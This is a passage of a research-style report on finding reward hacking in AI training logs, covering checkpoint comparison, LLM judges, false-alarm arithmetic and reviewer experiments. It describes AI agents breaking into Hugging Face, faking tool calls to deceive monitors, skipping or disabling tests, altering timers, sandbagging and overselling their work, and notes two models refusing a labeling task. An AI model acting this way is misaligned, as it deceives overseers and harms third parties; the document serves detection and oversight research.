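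Other thresholds are just as reasonable, so the researchers tried 12 combinations and reported the most common starting step along with the full range. In one run, the model learned to end its medical answers with a phrase such as "feel free to ask", and all 12 starting steps fell between 91 and 95. In another, it learned to arrange its answers in a fixed three-part structure, and the starting steps ranged from 301 to 443. A gradual change like the second has no single correct starting step, so a display that marks it with one vertical line implies too much precision.

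### Searching across checkpoints

Outside such an experiment, nobody can calculate $G(t)$, because the judge's hidden preference is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore built an automated investigator, a language model with tools for reading and counting, that was given only the tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step. In its successful searches, it sampled answers from across the run and looked for changes. It then measured how common the suspected trick was at a few widely spaced checkpoints and looked more closely at the steps between the two checkpoints where it became more common.

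The better of two versions of this investigator was off by 20 steps on average over the six runs. A simpler monitor, which judged a few answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing steps, raised no alarm in three of the runs. In two of those, the hack was a friendly closing remark, which looks harmless in any single answer. It becomes suspicious only when a reader sees that hardly any answers had it early in training and most had it later. All six runs contained a hack, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm on a run without one.

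No human reviewers tried the same search. The closest evidence comes from five of the researchers, who rated how visible the trick was in 120 answers without knowing which step each answer came from. All five gave the same rating on a three-point scale for 71% of the answers. People can therefore recognize these tricks fairly consistently once they are told what to look for, but finding an unknown trick is harder.

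### Why the first and last checkpoints are not enough

In one of Wang and colleagues' early trials, the investigator correctly concluded that a model was hacking its reward but misidentified when the hack began. The model had learned to fill its answers with the word "empower", starting at about step 116. The investigator compared mainly the first checkpoint with the last and reported that the hack had started at the last one, step 631. A version of the investigator that used a different language model searched the steps between them in the same run and put the start at step 115.

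Comparing two checkpoints can show that a behavior changed between them, but not when. The last checkpoint is an especially poor guess for when the change began, because the trick is usually most common by then. A supervisor who believed the wrong date might go back to step 600, where the word was less obvious to someone who wasn't looking for it, and continue training a policy that had already been hacking for almost 500 steps.

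Looking at a few more checkpoints solves most of the problem. A reviewer who knows that the hack is absent at step 1 and present at step 631 can find the exact onset by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. This takes nine checks (steps 316, 158, 79, 118, 98, 108, 113, 115 and 116), provided that every check gives the right answer.

The reviewer can misjudge a checkpoint. If 20% of the answers at step 158 contain the trick and the reviewer reads ten, there is an 11% chance that none of the ten contains it. The reviewer would then search the later half of the range and never return to the earlier half, where the hack began. The reviewer could also mistake an innocent use of "empower" for the hack, since the model sometimes used the word before then. Plotting how common the word is at ten or twenty checkpoints and then reading closely around the steepest part is safer, because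 the plot shows the rise even if one point is off.

The step at which a hack begins also affects which checkpoint can serve as a comparison group on a map. In one of the medical runs, the hack began at step 68. If a reviewer chose step 100 as the "early" group, both sets of answers would contain the hack, and the density difference would show less of it or none.

Reviewers can't rely on an earlier run to predict when hacking will become common in a new one. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained coding models 325 times in environments with known loopholes and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. This step varied considerably even between runs with identical settings. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. Models that hacked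 more often before training didn't always reach the 50% level sooner.

The most common fault early in training may not be the most common one later. In one environment, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the task. Deng and colleagues found that most programs that passed only these tests were at first simply incorrect, and few listed the expected answers outright. Yet programs that listed the answers came to dominate training. A chart of the faults at an early checkpoint would have put the simply incorrect programs at the top, but plotting each fault over several checkpoints could have shown which one was growing.

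## What investigations of very large agent logs show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left more records than a person could read in a working lifetime. People who investigate logs of this size use other language models to do most of the reading, so their findings depend on what they ask the models to look for and how often the models are wrong.

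### The OpenAI and Hugging Face logs

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Roughly a third of the programs cannot be broken into that way, and many agents assigned one of these looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

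Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

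The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a specific behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the entries that showed the behavior, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to read the results of three of the searches.

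### What the analysis agents got wrong

Wijk and colleagues call their analysis agents "often-unreliable" and warn that "we were not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". They did not catch an agent lying, but they found serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Either error could mislead a reviewer who compares checkpoints through an overview.

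The model also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent whose logs it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The model's account did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. An overview built from such accounts could show part of a break-in as routine software work.

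An early search for deception missed one of the investigation's main findings, which was that some agents had learned to fake their tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators came across this in follow-up work and added a search for transcript tampering, which led them to at least 96 transcripts with faked calls, about 7% of the total. The new search also missed some cases. The investigators also asked an agent to look for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found real examples of conflict between agents.

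The wording of a search also affected the counts. Under a strict reading of "interest in tampering with transcripts", about 20% of the agents counted, while looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

One overview of the incident in the published report charts the number of messages per hour by topic. Another, which readers can zoom into, draws a line for each agent that changes color when the agent finds the message board and when it joins the attack. This chart shows how quickly the attack spread. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined. A model assigned the labels used in both charts, and it separated two kinds of cheating so poorly that the investigators merged the two categories. The charts summarize behavior that the investigators had already named, so they are not evidence that an overview can reveal a new kind of hack.

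### Stating a behavior and counting it

Docent and Inspect Scout automate this kind of search. A language model checks each transcript for the behavior that the investigator has described. The investigator can then count the matching transcripts and open them.

Zhang's study of real coding sessions, by the Transluce team that makes Docent, took considerable human work before anything could be counted. The researchers first read individual sessions and chose two behaviors to measure: overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission.

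They then wrote detailed criteria for the judge. For example, if a test fails because its sample data lacks a required field, adding the field counts as a repair, but deleting the part of the test that failed counts as evasion. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching users. Zhang tried the criteria on 100 random sessions, checked cases the judge had called severe, and had a second model argue against severe verdicts.

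| | About 5,000 public sessions | About 3,600 Transluce sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The severe rates of about 2% apply only to the public sessions. Across all 8,600 sessions, each behavior was severe in about 1%. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. This concentration can't be seen in the overall rate, but it is obvious in Zhang's simple bar chart of cases per user. An overview can therefore show where cases are concentrated once a judge has counted them.

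The judge had more trouble with omissions, such as an agent that declares its code ready without starting a required review. A model has to check the whole transcript to catch the missing step. People had similar trouble with gaps in charts.

### How much reward hacking judges catch

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires transcripts that people have labeled. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts, including 103 in which an agent tried to hack its task without being prompted to and 1,014 that people had checked and found harmless. METR estimated that its researchers could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless transcripts during an evaluation. At that false-alarm rate, its best judge caught 87% of the reward hacking.

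*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson conclude that judges are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not yet good enough where people need to catch nearly every case.

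These catch rates may overstate how often judges would catch new kinds of hack. METR found the 103 examples by looking for abnormal scores and suspicious words, with some help from language models. A hack with an ordinary score and innocent wording was less likely to be included, so the test provides little evidence of how often judges would miss one.

Judges can also miss obvious hacks. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock so the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The altered code had a comment about the time "seen by the scorer". The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with timers.

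### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a judge catches 98% of hacks, one way to read "nearly all", and wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts. If 1% of the 10,000 transcripts in a log contain hacks, the judge will flag 98 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. A reviewer who opens all 593 will find a hack in about one of every six. At ten minutes each, the review will take about 99 hours.

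With a base rate $p$, a catch rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

| Base rate | Hacks flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The judge still saves a lot of reading, since finding 98 hacks by reading at random would take about 9,800 transcripts. But once hacks are rare, the workload depends almost entirely on the false alarms. Raising the catch rate from 87% to 98% finds 11 more hacks in this log but does not reduce the 495 false flags. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% cuts the false flags to 99, making half of all flags correct.

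False alarms also complicate the use that Hall and Thompson recommend, estimating how common a behavior is. In the example, the judge flags 5.9% of transcripts although only 1% contain a hack. If $F$ is the share flagged, an investigator can correct for this with

$$p = \frac{F - f}{d - f}.$$

The correction works only if the investigator knows the false-alarm rate on this particular log. If the true rate is 5.5% and the investigator assumes 5%, the estimate is about 1.5% instead of 1%. Reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts is safer. A reviewer who read 100 of the 593 would expect to find about 17 hacks, which puts the base rate at about 1%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. This estimate leaves out any hacks the judge missed.

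### Hacks that the judge's instructions do not name

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested a judge on a hack that the judge's instructions did not mention. In the simulated task, an agent had to process a set of required orders. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had completed, and it could edit the list. An agent that has completed two of four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two easy orders from elsewhere and completes them, its score rises to 67% (four of six) without any progress on the task.

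The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged none of the first five transcripts with this hack and none of 25 new ones. It missed them even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress, though it usually described the extra orders correctly. A smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A program with two fixed rules caught every case of two already known hacks.

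Kezendirane scripted the transcripts of the unfamiliar hack. Flash-Lite is also far from the strongest model available, so better judges may do better. But Claude Opus 4.6 also judged a hack acceptable until Hodoscope's designers described it. In both cases the model had seen the action and misjudged it. A map could still use the model's descriptions of what the agent did. Many descriptions of completing orders outside the required set might form a cluster, and a person could then decide whether the behavior was acceptable. Nobody has tried this with Kezendirane's transcripts.

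### What the log must contain

Neither a judge nor an overview can make up for missing transcripts. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators could check the completeness of the final set because the message board was a separate record of the same events. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and most of the others to a probable author.

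The faked tool calls are a problem even for a complete set of logs. A log of commands is usually better evidence than an agent's own report, but only if the agent cannot alter it. Wijk and colleagues found fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out more convincing ones.

Transcripts also leave out much of what happens between an agent's last action and its score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The agent tried to alter some stored build files, abandoned the attempt, and then submitted a proof whose code switched off part of the checker. It received full reward. Both actions look like cheating, but the attempted edit to the build files never reached the scorer. An investigator needs a record of what the scorer received in order to establish which action earned the reward.

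BenchShield collects such records from the system that runs the test. It was 96% accurate at distinguishing agents that had used a loophole from agents that only had one available, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. The lower figure is consistent with the high catch rates on METR's collection, because METR labeled attempts, which usually show in a transcript whether or not they work. Someone supervising training needs to know about both failed and successful attempts.

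System records are not always enough to identify cheating either. In another task, one agent worked out which customer records belonged together, while a second agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and submitted groupings based on them. Both submitted a correctly formatted file through the permitted route and received full reward. Recognizing the cheating required knowing that the downloaded files contained the answers.

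Some hacks are hard to see because they consist of many ordinary actions. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with shortcuts in the data. In one task, every label was a coin flip, so no honest method could be expected to predict more than 50% of new labels. But the agents could repeatedly test their predictions on a public set of labels, which had 20 labels in the smallest version. If an agent tries 100 unrelated sets of guesses, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets 15 or more right. By keeping the best set, the agent can report 75% accuracy without learning anything.

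Changing a model, scoring it and keeping the better version is normal engineering, so a map of single actions would place this agent's work among legitimate work. A reviewer who opened any one point would see nothing wrong. The evidence of reward hacking is the number of tries, together with a score that drops sharply on new data.

Prasad and colleagues gave their judges evidence from the whole run, including the score on a hidden test set. Two judges agreed closely overall but much less on the coin-flip task, where one flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. In runs labeled as hacks on that task, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with half a point lower in other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference does not independently confirm their verdicts. But it suggests that a scatter plot of each run's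 public score against its hidden score would be a useful overview. Runs that had exploited the public labels would appear well away from the diagonal, where the other runs would cluster.

### Dividing the work between judges and overviews

A person reading an overview cannot reliably count how often a behavior occurs across thousands of transcripts. A judge is better for this if someone can already describe the behavior, the transcripts contain the evidence, and the behavior is not so rare that false alarms far outnumber real cases. If the hack always leaves the same mark, such as an edit to a particular file, a fixed rule is cheaper to run and more reliable than a judge.

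Someone has to discover a behavior before anyone can write instructions for a judge to look for it. Zhang's team made its discovery by reading sessions, the METR and Redwood investigators found the faked tool calls while following up other results, and Hodoscope's designers found the copied answers on a map. Only the last discovery came from an overview, and nobody compared the methods on the same log. The investigations show that somebody has to look beyond known behaviors, but they don't show that an overview is the best way to do it.

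Relying on judges alone can also be falsely reassuring, because a clean result is evidence only against hacks that the judge could have detected. A supervisor who searches a training run for deleted tests and finds none has good evidence that no tests were deleted, but almost no evidence that no agent altered the clock. The supervisor will not think to check the clock until someone has seen an agent change it.

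## Tools that could make reviewers more effective, and how to test them

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for using an overview to find reward hacks in a training run. Experiments support some practices that such a procedure could include, and others are conjecture.

### A workflow for reviewing a training run

The reviewer's task is to find behavior that training has strengthened but the designers did not want. The table lists eight practices, roughly in order of use. Null panels are the decoy charts in a lineup.

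| Practice | Evidence for it | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Write down how behavior should have changed before looking | Koonchanok and colleagues' participants made about 12% fewer false discoveries when they drew their expectation first | Whether it narrows the search for hacks |
| Compare the late checkpoint with an earlier one | On ImpossibleBench, Hodoscope's comparison moved the first hack from position 62 on the reading list to position 4 | Whether it works when most changes are improvements |
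| Open the raw record with one click | Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers understood the key evidence in 86% of the tasks in which they reached it | Whether easy access leads reviewers to the right records |
| Read a random sample alongside the highlighted cases | By calculation, 300 random transcripts have a 95% chance of including a hack with a base rate of 1% | How many of these hacks reviewers would recognize |
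| Display what nobody has inspected | None | Whether it prevents overconfidence |
| Hide a suspicious pattern among null panels | People reading such lineups have sometimes outperformed statistical tests | Whether it works on maps of agents' actions |
| Confirm discoveries on fresh trajectories | Most of the insights that people reported in Zgraggen and colleagues' study were false | How much it would improve reviewers' estimates |
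| Put no green ticks on unchecked claims | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants were surer of the wrong answers they accepted when the display had check marks | Whether the marks caused the confidence |

The display of what nobody has inspected has the weakest support. In the experiments that Becker and colleagues describe, showing people where they had not yet looked did not make them search more thoroughly. A list of unread transcripts might not improve a search either, but it could limit what reviewers claim afterward. If someone has read 40 random transcripts and found no hack, the screen could show that this result is still consistent with hacks in as many as 7% of transcripts. It could also list the unopened clusters.

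One-click access to a record helps only if the record contains the evidence reviewers need. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. For a coding agent, the record behind each point should include the commands, the changed files and whatever the scorer received.

The display could put each of the agent's claims beside the relevant evidence, for example "agent reports that all tests passed" next to "no test command in the log". A green tick would appear only after a person or a fixed rule had checked the claim against records the agent could not alter.

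### A session with a coding agent

In an invented example, a team trains an agent to repair bugs and rewards it when the project's tests pass. A reviewer compares 3,000 trajectories from step 200 with 3,000 from step 800. Before opening the map, the reviewer predicts in writing that the later agent will run the tests more often and make fewer edits per repair.

The map, colored by density difference, shows more test runs at step 800, as expected. It also shows a new cluster with summaries such as "Changed the category label of a test". The reviewer clicks on ten of its points and reads the raw records. In eight of them, the agent had labeled a failing test "slow". The project's settings skip slow tests, so the remaining tests passed and the agent got full reward. In the other two, the instructions had asked for the label.

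The reviewer then reruns the eight programs the agent edited, with every test switched on. Seven fail, which confirms that the agent earned its reward in those cases by avoiding a test. In the eighth case, the agent had gone on to fix the bug, so the program would have passed even if the agent hadn't avoided the test.

To find out when the trick began, the reviewer maps some of the checkpoints in between. Steps 300 and 350 differ only slightly, possibly by chance. Software hides the real map among 19 null panels, using a different set for each of two colleagues who have not seen the real map. Both pick it out. If they were guessing, the chance of both being right would be 1 in 400. The raw records behind the cluster show that the difference comes from the same trick.

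The reviewer also reads 40 random transcripts from step 800. Three contain the trick. In a fourth, the agent made the program hide an error message instead of fixing its cause. The map placed this action among ordinary changes to error handling, so a reviewer who relied on the map alone would probably have missed it. One case in 40 is weak evidence of how common this second hack is, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 13%.

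For the first hack, the reviewer predicts in writing that it occurs in at least 5% of attempts at step 800 and in under 1% at step 200. The team then runs 400 new attempts with each saved checkpoint. A short program flags attempts in which a test failed at some point and did not run at the end. It finds the hack in 36 attempts at step 800 (9%, ±3 percentage points) and in one at step 200. The reviewer noticed the cluster because it was unusually dense in the first set of trajectories, but that cannot have inflated a count based on new attempts.

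An agent could get the same result in other ways, such as renaming the test so that the software doesn't find it. To catch these variants, the reviewer writes a rule telling an automated judge to flag any attempt in which the agent's actions kept a test that failed earlier from running at the end, unless the instructions called for it. The reviewer includes one example of the hack and one of an honest use of the "slow" label.

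The team has to check the judge on labeled transcripts that the reviewer did not use to write the rule. These transcripts should include other known hacks, because examples made one strong judge worse in the Hodoscope study. They should also be as long as the team's own transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models as judges, and the best two were right about 93% of the time. But the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of multi-step agent transcripts than on the other material.

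Deng and colleagues warn that subtracting reward whenever the judge raises a flag can teach a model to disguise its hacking. Counting skipped tests as failures would remove the loophole without giving the agent a reason to hide anything from the judge.

### How airports test their screeners

The team in this example still doesn't know what share of hacks its reviewers miss. Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs almost never reach the checkpoint. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it.

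*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that threat image projection makes targets less rare, gives screeners regular feedback and measures how well they do. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether the scores mean anything. They analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one airport saw over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

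$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would therefore take almost four times as many images. The tests also became less informative as screeners improved. By the last six months, most screeners caught nearly everything, and reaching 0.7 took 189 images.

Scores on planted images also predicted who would catch real items. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching them. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones, so their scores on planted images overestimated how well they detected real items.

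### Whether planted targets improve detection

Evidence that planting improves detection comes mainly from the laboratory. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students searched for two rare letters, and the researchers added displays that always contained one of them. The share of targets found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted most often and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people first looked at shapes that resembled the planted letter.

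*Relative Prevalence* supports the same conclusion. It reports that when one target appeared in 45% of displays and another in 5%, the unequal frequencies contributed to people's errors. A team that plants only deleted tests might therefore teach its reviewers to find deleted tests and little else. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, but the detailed performance data are secret.

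Unrealistic planted threats are another problem. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, they judged 34% of them unrealistic, including 65% of those with threats among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with threats inside bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then tested 83 other screeners and found that threats lying at an odd angle were easier to spot. This had little effect on overall scores, since without the odd angles the miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to about 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered more, as leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. Similarly, planting a crude hack in a short, simple transcript would inflate reviewers' scores.

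Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was planted in it. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a suspicious transcript was not planted might dismiss a real hack. The software could prevent this by revealing whether a transcript was planted only after the reviewer has written a verdict.

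### Planting hacks in a training log

If the team plants hacks in the log before the software builds the overview, the test covers every step from how the software condenses the log to how well the reviewer understands the overview. The software would have to remove the planted trajectories before anyone counts hacks or trains on the log.

Giving each reviewer 100 planted transcripts is hardly practical, since reading them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. A team could instead pool its reviewers' results. Suppose they inspect 60 runs with planted hacks and catch 33. Their detection rate is 55%, give or take 13 percentage points. If a run has a 30% chance of containing a hack before review, a review that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 16%. Real hacks may be harder to catch than planted ones, so 16% is probably too low.

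Several collections could supply the hacks. Roth and colleagues label hacks automatically by placing a layer of software, called a wrapper, between the agent and a text game. The wrapper gives the agent a simulated file system that contains loopholes, and every action passes through it. For each loophole, the designer writes a function

$$h(o,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if action } a \text{ after observation } o \text{ uses the loophole}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

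In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, the planted bug accepts a word that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. The designers can also make a loophole easy to find by telling the agent where the answer file is, or harder to find by encrypting the file. Across 12 models, the average rate of hacking ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. Most models hacked more in harder games, and all hacked less when the instructions forbade it, so an experimenter can adjust the base rate. However, these are games, not coding tasks, and the function that counts hacks also counts an agent that opens the answer file out of curiosity.

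TRACE, a collection of coding transcripts by Deshpande and colleagues, has 268 transcripts with hacks and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from a list of 54 kinds of hack, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually. Three software engineers then labeled the transcripts independently and accepted about 81% of them. They rated the transcripts' realism at 2.96 out of 3. The transcripts without hacks take some effort to recognize as such, which makes the collection useful for measuring false alarms. But each transcript is about a different invented project, so one placed in a real training log might stand out.

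Records of real attempts would blend in better. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate attempts by three models on 331 command-line tasks. An experimenter could mix these in any proportion, but would need to decide whether reviewers see the agents' reasoning, which can reveal a hack. When the reasoning was removed, the chance that a judge rated a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest attempt fell from 97% to 92%.

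For complete training runs, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a coding environment with a hackable and a non-hackable version. A hack can earn the same reward as a correct solution, so the reward curve doesn't reveal the hack. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million attempts in their 325 runs, with the reward and any detected hack at each step, and plan to release the data. Both studies used programming puzzles, which are shorter and easier to review than an agent's edits to a whole project.

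### The missing experiment

An experiment could randomly assign reviewers to four groups. One would get only the raw logs, with a text search. The others would also get an overview, an automated judge's flags, or both. Each reviewer would spend 30 minutes on each of four training runs of 3,000 trajectories. One run would have a hack in 10% of its trajectories, one would have a hack in 1%, and two would have none.

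The clean runs should contain conspicuous but harmless changes, so that reviewers can't do well by reporting every unusual cluster. The judge's instructions should describe the hack for only half of the hacked runs, because the main argument for overviews is that they can reveal hacks nobody has described.

For each run, reviewers would say whether it contains a hack and estimate the probability that it does. To score a hit, they would have to point to a transcript and explain the hack, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The experimenters would also record false alarms and the time to the first correct finding. They should tell reviewers that half of all runs in the study contain a hack, so everyone starts from the same probability.

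False reassurance could then be calculated by comparing reviewers' estimates with the truth in the runs they passed as clean. These results are invented:

| | Raw logs | Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs caught | 40% | 60% |
| Clean runs wrongly reported | 10% | 10% |
| Share of passed runs that contain a hack | 40% | 31% |
| Reviewers' average estimate of that share | 38% | 15% |
| False reassurance | 2 points | 16 points |

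In this example, the overview helps people catch more hacks but also makes them much too confident about the runs they pass. Researchers who measured only hits would conclude that the overview worked and miss the overconfidence.

The number of reviewers depends on the size of the effect. To detect a rise in the detection rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real), each group needs about

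$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

people. For a rise from 40% to 60%, this gives 95, and a slightly more cautious formula gives 97. Four groups would need almost 400 people. With 12 people per group, the chance of detecting the same rise would be only about 17%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take almost 390 people per group.

Four groups of 97 people would cost about $15,500, at two hours per person and the $20 an hour that Deshpande and colleagues paid their engineers. People who supervise training at a leading laboratory would cost far more, so a team could run the main study with software engineers and repeat part of it with a smaller group of these specialists.

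The result would count against overviews if people with an overview caught no more hacks than people who spent the same time with raw logs. If the two groups of 97 scored equally, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 points worse to 14 points better, which would rule out a 20-point benefit but not a 10-point one. The result would also count against overviews if adding one to the judge did not help people catch hacks that the judge's instructions did not describe. If the overview raised both hits and false reassurance, as in the invented results, a team could still use it to look for hacks but should not treat a clean-looking map as a reason to approve a run.
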